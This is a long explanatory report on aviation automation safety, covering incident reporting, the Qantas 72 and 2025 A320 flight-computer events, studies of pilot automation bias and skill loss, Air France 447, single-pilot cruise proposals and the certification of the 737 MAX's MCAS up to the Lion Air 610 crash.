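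Many airlines download recorded data from routine flights and search it for unusual events, such as a steep descent close to the ground. Since 2001, FAA rules have generally barred the agency from using data from approved programmes to punish airlines or pilots, except for crimes and deliberate violations. The data show problems nobody reported, but they don't record what the pilots believed the aircraft was doing. Airlines must also report certain equipment failures to the FAA.

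After a serious event, independent investigators collect the recorders, test the equipment and interview the crew. They depend on the manufacturer for much of the technical knowledge, so its engineers usually take part. Investigations can be slow, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes the airline association's worry that late reports are holding back safety improvements.

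**Risk assessment.** The manufacturer and the regulator then estimate what would happen if the fleet kept flying unchanged. In an invented example, a fault appears once in 10 million flight hours and destroys the aircraft one time in ten. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 18 million hours a year in total, so the fault would appear about 1.8 times a year and destroy an aircraft about once every five and a half years. Giving airlines a year to make the repair would carry a much greater risk than giving them a month. But an estimate based on one event is very uncertain, and a mistake in it leads to the wrong deadline.

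The manufacturer can send airlines a notice, but only an airworthiness directive binds them. The FAA normally proposes a directive, invites comments and then issues a final version with a deadline. In an emergency, it can skip the comments and send the directive straight to owners.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. At 37,000 feet, one of its three units for measuring speed, height and attitude began sending false values, including brief spikes in the reported angle at which the wing met the air. The autopilot disconnected. About two minutes later the flight computers pushed the nose down sharply, and the aircraft lost several hundred feet. Less than three minutes after that, they pushed the nose down again. The movements threw people against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were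 hurt, 12 of them seriously. The crew made an emergency landing at Learmonth in Western Australia.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained the cause in its final report in December 2011. The flight computers received the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of two of them. If one of these two differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds instead of the average. This handled almost every kind of bad data. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could treat it as valid. They then responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and lowered the nose.

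Although the aircraft had three sensors and several computers, one faulty unit could still move the controls because the rule for comparing the sensors was flawed. Nobody had identified this pattern of spikes when assessing the design. The computers followed their specification, which fits Rushby's finding that flight software failures usually come from poor requirements. The function that misfired was envelope protection, which prevents stalls but also gave the software enough control over the aircraft to injure people.

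Airbus and the regulators first changed crew procedures. Within about a week, Airbus told crews how to switch off a unit that showed these symptoms. On 27 December a similar fault appeared on another Qantas A330. The crew followed the instructions and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then revised the procedure, and in January 2009 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversees Airbus designs, made it mandatory in an emergency directive. Airbus later rewrote the comparison rule.

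The investigators knew of only one such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That rate would meet the limit for a hazardous failure but would be about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one. With a single event, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in a billion hours to one in 5 million, so even this large record is not enough to establish which standard the design met. The same sensor unit had sent similar spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006 without causing a pitch-down, but nobody recognised the pattern until after the accident.

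The investigators never established what made the unit fail. They considered whether a high-energy particle from space had disturbed its electronics, but found too little evidence to decide. Radiation came up again 17 years later.

### The A320 action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancun to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial database of US investigation records, lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants among the 124 people on board. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, the autopilot corrected the movement after four to five seconds. The drop probably happened while control was switching between the two computers that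 normally handle the elevators and ailerons (ELACs).

| Date | Event | Days since the upset |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | The nose drops and the crew divert to Tampa | 0 |
| By 5 November | JetBlue has replaced one ELAC and returned the aircraft to service | 6 |
| 7 November | US investigators report a probable link to switching between ELACs | 8 |
| 28 November | Airbus warns airlines, and EASA and the FAA issue emergency orders | 29 |
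| 29 November | The European order takes effect | 30 |
| 1 December | Fewer than 100 aircraft still need the fix | 32 |
| 8 July 2026 | EASA replaces the emergency order with a longer-term one | 251 |

AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* describes how JetBlue used recorded flight data to trace the aircraft's sudden descent to one of its computers and reported the fault to the FAA. The aircraft was flying again by 5 November, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). To the airline, this looked like one broken part, but Airbus's engineers then found a problem that could affect the whole fleet. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need. High-energy particles can change a stored 0 to a 1, and the software normally has to detect and reject such errors. Airbus's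 notice to airlines, quoted by AeroInside, traced the weakness to one type of elevator aileron computer (ELAC) running software version L104.

The regulators acted on the worst case they could foresee. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA warned that a malfunction could move the elevator far enough to overload the structure and prevent continued safe flight and landing, which would be a catastrophic failure by definition. The FAA therefore issued the directive without first taking public comments. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base.

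The fix was mostly to return to the previous software, L103+. ch-aviation, an airline news service, said this took a few hours at most, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA estimated three hours of work per aircraft and expected about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft of these types to need it. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December airlines had fixed nearly all of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft worldwide.

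The order withdrew permission to fly the A320 with one version of its flight computers' software until that version was replaced by one with a better record. It did not reduce the computers' authority in general. This was possible because the earlier version still existed and had a long service record. The case also supports Littlewood's advice to treat changed software as new, since the update had probably introduced a weakness that the older version lacked.

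The response was fast once Airbus understood the problem, but that took a month, and A320s with the same software carried passengers throughout. The explanation is also less certain than the announcement suggested. NTSB Reports describes the software's design only as a possible contributing factor in a continuing investigation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued eight months after the upset, still describes the computer's malfunction as a possible contributing factor and does not mention the sun. The directive kept the ban on L104 but allowed airlines to install later approved versions.

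Regulators restricted a system after 22 minor injuries, without waiting for deaths or a proven cause. This is the best evidence in the fleet record that a system's authority can be reduced when its safety comes into doubt. Testing and analysis before the update had missed a fault that regulators considered potentially catastrophic. They still relied on Airbus to find the problem, because it had the software's specification, the recorded data and engineers who knew the system, and nobody outside the company could have found it as quickly.

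### The 83% fall in US fatality risk

Regulators can also study many events together instead of waiting for a single event to force a decision. In 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the US fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to work toward that goal.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) sorted past fatal accidents by main category, such as loss of control or flight into terrain, and looked for the problems that led to each one. It then estimated how much each proposed measure would have reduced the risk in those accidents if every airline had adopted it, and compared that benefit with the cost. The chosen measures included terrain warning equipment, new procedures and extra training. Airlines adopted many of them voluntarily, before or without a regulation. CAST later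 added pooled airline data and confidential reports to look for risks that had not yet caused a crash.

CAST reported that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. This figure comes from the accident record, not from analysts' estimates of what each safety measure should achieve. The FAA credits the fall partly to CAST's work and partly to new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

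A before-and-after comparison is a weak test, because no similar group of airlines went without the programme. US airlines also have so few fatal accidents that the result depends heavily on which years are counted. Two crashes in 1996, of a ValuJet DC-9 and a TWA 747, killed 340 people, so a baseline including that year would make almost any later period look good. The period ended in 2008, just before a Colgan Air turboprop stalled near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. The real improvement was probably large, since the US record stayed very good for many years afterwards, but the 83% figure is more precise than the evidence supports.

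### Warnings that led to no action

Incident reports help only if someone with the power to act reads them. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The helicopter route left at most 75 feet between helicopters and planes approaching one runway. According to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026), the FAA already had reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft. Local controllers had also repeatedly raised concerns. The FAA was supposed to review helicopter routes every year but gave investigators no evidence that it had done so recently.

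WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026) reports that investigators named the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause in their final report. The case concerned airspace, not automatic controls, so it is weak evidence of how carefully the FAA handles software faults. It does show that collecting reports is much easier than acting on them. The JetBlue event had an injured crew, a recorder and a manufacturer looking for the cause, while the close calls in Washington had injured nobody and no single one forced a decision. Officials changed the helicopter routes within weeks of the collision.

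## Studies of pilots working with automation

Engineers usually assume in their safety assessments that the crew will respond correctly to a failure. Test pilots fly new aircraft and judge the workload, but they know the systems unusually well, and the US rules for large aircraft did not generally require designers to account for crew errors until 2013. Psychologists have tested the engineers' assumption by watching how ordinary airline pilots in simulators respond when the automation behaves unexpectedly. Their experiments are small, but they measure how the crew and the equipment perform together.

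### Losing track of what the autopilot is doing

A modern autopilot has many modes, each with its own target. In one mode it holds a rate of descent, and in another it follows a path that the pilots typed into the flight management system, the computer that stores the route, heights and speeds. The autopilot can change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches its target height. Usually, only a few letters on a display show the pilots which mode is active.

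Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how well Boeing 737-300 pilots kept track of these changes. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% said there were modes or features they did not understand. In one reported case, the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending because the crew had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The percentages may overstate the problem because few pilots replied, and those who had been surprised had more reason to.

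The researchers then tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 on the line, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. Most had no trouble with routine work such as changing the route, but they did much worse on unusual events:

- Just before take-off, the experimenters asked how the pilots would abandon it at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Sixteen left out disconnecting the throttle. Below 64 knots it would push the engines back towards take-off power after the pilot had closed them.
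- Only three pilots could name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's radio beams. Seven could not name any, and seven others mixed methods that worked with methods that did not. A pilot told to turn away from other traffic at that point would have little time to experiment.
- When the experimenters switched off the signal for the descent path, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. The only sign was that some symbols had disappeared.

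With 20 pilots, the true share who would forget the throttle could be from about 56% to 94%. The pilots described what they would do, and some said afterwards that they would have held the throttles closed by hand. They came from one airline, flew one type of aircraft and had no help from a second pilot. But they were licensed, or nearly licensed, to fly the aircraft with passengers, so their training had left gaps in what they knew about it.

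Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots would notice from the aircraft's behaviour that it was in the wrong mode. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches using a mode that controls the angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter secretly selected the mode that controls the rate of descent, and the aircraft began to descend much too fast. Ten of the pilots did not notice until the aircraft was well off its path. Investigators suspected the same mix-up in the 1992 crash of an Air Inter A320, where a setting intended as 3.3 degrees would have produced a descent of 3,300 feet a minute in the other mode.

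*Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*, a simulator study of the A320, found that pilots still made mode errors in this newer design and that the automation still surprised them. The study attributed these problems to poor coordination between people and machines, not just to the pilots. This matters for certification because an autopilot can work as specified while the crew and autopilot together do something that neither the designer nor the pilot intended.

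### Trusting a false warning

Pilots can also understand the automation's output and believe it when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads people to miss problems the automation does not report, and to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. During one flight, the warning system indicated an engine fire, but the engine's other instruments were normal. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that virtually all pilots shut down an engine in response to such a false message. Mosier and colleagues also report that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there.

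A pilot who is unsure whether an engine is on fire has good reason to shut it down, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine or engines, while a real fire can destroy the aircraft. The more serious finding is that pilots believed they had confirmed the warning when they had not. A safety assessment that counts the crew as an independent check on the warning system would be wrong in such a case.

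The researchers also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, so it may reflect a difference between careful and less careful pilots. It does not show that an airline could create the same attitude.

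In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students perform a simple simulated flying task that required them to respond to 100 events. Half had a computer aid that told them when to act, and the other half had no aid. The students with the aid knew that it sometimes made mistakes and that their other instruments were always right. The aid failed to prompt them on six events, and they missed an average of 2.4 of these, while students without the aid missed 0.2. The aid gave wrong advice on six other events, and the students followed it 3.9 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

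A second experiment in the same report compared students working alone with students in pairs. The pairs were just as likely as the individuals to miss problems the aid failed to flag and to follow its bad advice. Airline crews, unlike the students, have procedures for checking each other's work, but the result is evidence against the idea that a second person automatically catches the first one's misplaced trust in the aid.

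### What happens to pilots' own skills

If the automation fails, pilots may need skills they have hardly used for years. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew with the automation on, with parts of it off, and by hand using only the basic instruments. A second pilot carried out routine tasks but was told not to point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

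The 16 pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, although only two of them ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble thinking through the flight without the computers. When they had to navigate using older radio beacons and a paper chart, only one completed the arrival, approach and climb-out without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the approach, and three descended below the minimum safe height. Most could still operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

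The experimenters also created instrument failures and turned off the system that would normally have announced them. When one altimeter gave a false reading, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 still followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed together, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Most lowered the nose in response, but only five added power, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times before they resolved the problem.

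The experimenters also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7% of the time when they flew on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This fits the idea that pilots lose these skills when they stop following what the automation does, but it could also be that less able pilots are more easily distracted.

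The study by Casner and colleagues cannot show by itself that automation caused the decline, because they tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of similar pilots who had flown less automated aircraft. They relied partly on older research, which found that pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to follow procedures and keep track of the flight. More practice may not help if it is the wrong kind, since pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

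### The 2013 working group

Simulator studies can show that a problem exists, but not how often it matters on real flights. To look for such problems on real flights, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and an FAA advisory committee set up a group that included regulators, airlines, pilots' unions, Airbus and Boeing. The group reviewed 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and data that trained observers had collected in the cockpit on more than 9,000 normal flights.

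The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) credits automated systems with much of the improvement in safety. The working group also found that pilots sometimes relied on these systems too much and were reluctant to intervene, that confusion over modes continued, and that pilots had weaknesses in hand-flying, including just after taking over from the automation. Crews usually handled equipment failures well but had more difficulty when no checklist fitted the problem.

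The group found that regulators who approve aircraft lacked some of the expertise they needed in how people use equipment, and did not always consider, from the crew's point of view, how a new system would work with existing ones. It also found that pilots frequently correct problems before they become dangerous, and that the aviation system is designed to rely on this. Very few data sources record these corrections, so nobody can say how much of the automation's good record is due to the crews.

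Sarter and Woods were members of the group, so its findings on mode confusion are not fully independent of their research. But the group also included the manufacturers, who had a commercial reason to object to those findings. According to *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a summary of the report, several accidents involving similar weaknesses happened after the group finished collecting its data.

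### Air France Flight 447

The accident that best fits these studies happened on 1 June 2009, when an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. About eight minutes later, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the computers disconnected the autopilot, and the pilots had to fly in alternate law, a control mode that does not prevent a stall.

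| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes manual control and begins to raise the nose |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, close to the top of a climb to about 38,000 feet |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

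The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute at the start. If the crew had held the aircraft's existing attitude and power, it would probably have flown on safely, as other A330s had done after similar faults. But the co-pilot kept pulling back, and none of the three pilots identified the stall aloud. The stall warning made it harder to recognize the stall because it stopped when the aircraft was flying so slowly that the computers rejected the sensor readings. It started again when the co-pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to bring the danger back.

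The French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. In their final report, published in 2012, they also criticised the industry's design assumption that any crew would first keep control of the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the fault and choose the right procedure. But a sudden surprise can confuse the whole crew, and then every safeguard that depends on the crew fails at once, which is known in reliability theory as a common-cause failure.

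Air France 447 is one case, and its pilots made extreme mistakes, but most pilots in the 747 simulator five years later also responded badly to false airspeed readings, even though they were expecting an experiment. Flight 447's computers gave up control when they lost reliable data, as designed. The weakness was that the designers had treated the pilots as a fallback without testing whether crews could take over at night, at high altitude and without warning.

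### Has automation still lowered the total risk?

Defenders of automation can accept these findings and still argue that it has made flying safer. The newest generation of airliners has had less than a third of the previous generation's fatal accident rate. Woods and Sarter, who study the problems with automation, acknowledged in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Applications* (1998) that new cockpit technology had improved safety and costs.

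Skitka's experiment shows that an automated aid can improve people's overall performance while making them do worse when it fails. On the 88 events when the aid was right, students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than students working alone. On the 12 events when it was silent or wrong, they gave about six fewer. Overall, students scored 89 out of 100 with the aid and 84 without it. But the aid would make things worse if a mistake on one of the 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88. A more reliable aid would have a larger advantage, unless people responded by checking it less.

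The same reasoning applies to a fleet. Suppose that 100 flights in a million run into a situation that demands skilled flying, and crews mishandle 1% of these situations, causing one accident. Automation then prevents 90 of the situations, but crews lose practice and mishandle 5% of the remaining ten. The accident rate falls by half. If training restored the 1% rate of mishandling, the accident rate would fall to a tenth of the original. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a loss of skill can matter even while the accident rate is falling.

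Separating the two effects would require three kinds of evidence:

1. Airlines would have to count how often the automation hands control back, including the times when the crew coped and nobody filed a report. Recorded flight data could supply much of this.
2. They would have to compare how often crews mishandle these events, according to how recently and how often the pilots had flown by hand. The events should be similar, because a loss of airspeed at night in a storm is harder than one in clear daylight.
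3. An airline could randomly assign some pilots to extra hand-flying and practice with unfamiliar failures, then test everyone months later with a fault they did not expect. This would show whether practice causes better performance, which the comparison between existing pilots cannot.

None of the studies described here did all of this. They give good evidence that crews are a less reliable fallback than certification tends to assume, but they do not show how many accidents this causes.

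### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Long-haul flights often carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting while two remain at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. This would let airlines fly some long routes with two pilots instead of three. The autopilot already does most of the flying in cruise, but equipment would have to take over some of the second pilot's other work, such as noticing when the pilot at the controls has fallen asleep or made a mistake.

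EASA commissioned a study, led by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, on flying with one pilot at the controls. The researchers identified the hazards and assessed whether available equipment and procedures could make this as safe as having two pilots at the controls. They concluded in 2025 that equivalent safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits.

Leaving one pilot at the controls while the other rests carries several risks. The lone pilot could become ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing. The resting pilot would need time to wake up, return to the controls and understand the situation, and people think slowly for some minutes after waking. Nobody would cross-check the lone pilot's actions, or be at the controls when that pilot went to the toilet. In an emergency, there may be little time for the resting pilot to take over. On Air France 447, the captain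 returned within two minutes of the autopilot disconnecting, but the aircraft was already in a deep stall and he had less than three minutes to work out what was happening.

Findings on automation bias complicate the comparison, because a second pilot may share the first one's misplaced trust in the automation. Nobody has shown that two pilots catch every error that one would miss. A second pilot is more clearly useful when the first falls ill or asleep, since this is less likely to happen to both at once.

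The study found that supporters of flying with one pilot in cruise did not have the evidence to prove that it is as safe as flying with two, and EASA treated that as a reason to wait. The study did not show that the practice is dangerous. Pilots' unions had also campaigned hard against the proposal. Even so, EASA kept the existing requirement because of specific failures that nobody had shown how to handle, though airlines stood to save money and the autopilot had decades of service behind it. This is close to the test set out at the start for whether evidence limits the authority given to automation.

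EASA has since turned its attention to whether "smart cockpit" technology, such as systems that monitor whether a pilot is alert, can make flights with two pilots safer. Airlines could then gather evidence about the equipment while a second pilot is there to limit the harm if, for example, a monitor misses that the other pilot has fallen asleep. British European Airways similarly used its automatic landing system in clear weather before relying on it in fog.

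## The 737 MAX: how MCAS gained authority beyond its evidence

EASA kept two pilots at the controls because nobody had shown that one was enough. Boeing and the FAA, by contrast, let MCAS, a software function on the 737 MAX, push the aircraft's nose down, even though most of the evidence for its safety came from a much weaker version. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

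Two investigations give the most detail about how this happened. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, covers the first crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the FAA certified the flight controls. The review's members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA set up the review, but none of the FAA staff who took part had worked on certifying the MAX.

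### Why larger engines led to MCAS

Boeing was under pressure to compete with the A320neo, a more efficient version of the Airbus A320, according to a legal news site's summary of a congressional investigation (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Boeing responded by fitting the 737, a 1960s design, with engines that have larger fans and burn less fuel.

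The engines needed new housings, which made the aircraft handle worse when the wing met the air at a steep angle. The rules don't allow the control column to become easier to pull as the aircraft nears a stall, because a pilot could then stall it by accident. Boeing's tests and analysis suggested that the MAX would break this rule. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like the previous 737 for pilots to switch without simulator training.

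Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed a steep angle of attack. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer that follow the control column. They tilt the stabilizer itself with electric switches, which is called trimming, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the column.

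Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed because the MAX version differed in important ways and used the stabilizer to change how heavy the control column felt, a use the rules had never covered.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for hard turns at high speed and let it move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed. Slow air pushes less on the stabilizer, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

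| | First design | Certified design |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds covered | High | High and low |
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Duration at 0.27° per second | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |
| Share of the 4.2° available in the nose-down direction | One seventh | Three fifths |
| Uncorrected activations needed to reach the end of the range | 7 | 2 |

MCAS could also act repeatedly. If a pilot used the trim switches, even briefly, MCAS reset and could move the stabilizer again five seconds later, from wherever the stabilizer then was. A pilot who corrected only part of each movement would end up further out of trim every time.

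On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped any electric nose-down movement of the stabilizer. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was operating. Pilots could still turn off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches.

MCAS also relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft has two. The two flight control computers alternated from flight to flight, and each used only the sensor on its own side. They did not compare readings, so one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

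The original limit of 0.6 degrees was a safeguard because MCAS would have reached it in about two seconds and stopped, probably before a pilot could react. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, the pilot's response time determined how far the aircraft went out of trim. The crew had become the main protection against a sensor fault, so Boeing needed much better evidence about how crews would behave.

### What Boeing tested and assumed

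Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as a major failure, which meant it was allowed to happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. Boeing reasoned that pilots could keep the nose up with the column alone and then trim away the force. Only hazardous and catastrophic failures require a fault tree, so Boeing did not draw one for these movements. A fault tree would have shown that a single sensor could cause them.

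Boeing classified the same fault as hazardous in the wider range of conditions outside normal flight. The limit for a hazardous fault was one in 10 million hours, but Boeing assumed that the aircraft would be in those conditions only a thousandth of the time, so a fault that occurred once in 10,000 hours could still meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on flight testing and was not meant for this calculation.

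Boeing's pilots tested a faulty MCAS activation in a simulator, but only with stabilizer movements of up to 0.6 degrees at high speed. The engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of giving MCAS a false sensor reading, so the pilots did not face the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude displays that a false reading would also cause. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but decided they would be no worse than one, because they assumed a pilot would fully correct each movement.

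A separate analysis of the angle-of-attack sensors covered only the worst case, in which one sensor fails and the other gives false readings. Boeing judged this combination unlikely enough to accept the design. It did not separately analyse a single false reading, even though that was much more likely and could now move the stabilizer. KNKT counted 25 stall warnings, most due to sensor failures, at or soon after take-off on 737s over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million hours, which is rare enough for a condition classed as hazardous but 100 times too frequent for one classed as catastrophic.

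Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds of recognising a fault. The figure came from FAA guidance that asks test pilots to wait three seconds after recognition, so that tests allow for a slower crew. If recognition took another second, MCAS, which moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, would move it slightly more than one degree before the pilots responded. The guidance dates to at least 1968, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. Earlier studies of pilots had found that surprised crews often take much longer.

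Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment after raising the limit but considered high speed the critical case, so it left the system safety assessment unchanged. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the version that covered only high speeds. Boeing revised the software's requirements twice more before certification.

### Who knew about the final design

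Boeing told the FAA's flight test staff about MCAS's higher limit and updated a description of the system. But it gave different groups different information, and the safety documents still described the weaker version, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change.

The FAA had delegated part of its work to company designees. An FAA office of 45 people, 24 of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's designee organisation. The FAA initially kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents but later handed it to the designees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on designees from elsewhere in Boeing. It believed that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded further analysis and found that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

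In March 2016 Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the pilots' manual and from the list of differences between the MAX and the previous 737. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered any fault. The FAA agreed, but the meeting minutes did not formally record the reasons. The FAA group that set the training requirements did not understand MCAS well enough to judge what pilots needed to learn. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

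### Rules for a changed aircraft

The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending the existing 737 certificate, which dated from 1967. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), a preliminary report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The manufacturer of a derivative must meet current rules for the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect, with some exceptions. Much of the rest can stay under older rules.

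The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous model, and none of the changes to the aircraft affected them. MCAS relied on them, but the certification process did not include a check of which old parts a new function depended on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on changed aircraft, but that the rule was inadequate for interactions like this one.

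Boeing also received exceptions from newer rules on crew alerts, partly because different alerts might confuse pilots who moved between the older 737 and the MAX. This argument assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the older 737. But some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the second flight to crash had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot.

### Lion Air Flight 610

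On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX after the captain's speed and height displays had failed repeatedly over the previous days. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. Xtra Aerospace, an American company that had repaired it, had most likely set it wrongly with substitute test equipment for which the company had no written instructions. A check after installation should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the results, and the photographs he gave investigators as evidence showed a different aircraft.

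The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening. As it took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times in about three minutes and 40 seconds, until they used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer's electric motor. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit had warned them that the aircraft was diving. They continued to Jakarta, trimming by hand. KNKT considered the decision to continue highly unusual, since crews in 18 of 27 similar cases had turned back after a stall warning at take-off.

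The captain logged the conflicting speed and height readings and a warning light, but not the stall warning, the nose-down movements or the cutout switches. An engineer in Jakarta worked on the reported symptoms and released the aircraft. Lion Air's safety department did not process the captain's separate report until the next working day.

The aircraft took off again the next morning as Flight 610. The left computer always ran MCAS first after the aircraft powered up, so MCAS again used the faulty sensor. If the computers had kept alternating, the right one would have run MCAS using a good sensor.

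The captain repeatedly trimmed the nose up and kept control, while the first officer struggled to find and complete the right checklist. The captain then handed over control without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died, as Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* reports. The first officer's training records had already noted problems with handling the aircraft and identifying checklists. The crew had not declared an emergency, and air traffic controllers added to their workload by giving them eight heading changes.

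The findings about maintenance and the crew deserve considerable weight, because a properly set sensor would have prevented this crash and a complete log entry might have led the mechanics to the fault. But they do not excuse the design, because the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic applies whatever caused the failure. The two flights also show that qualified crews can respond differently to the same fault, which Boeing had not considered.

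| What Boeing assumed | What happened on the two Lion Air flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots would trim quickly after each movement | On Flight 610, the captain pulled back within two seconds but trimmed only after about ten the first time and eight the second |
| The column alone could counter an MCAS fault | The force on the column reached 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft still descended |
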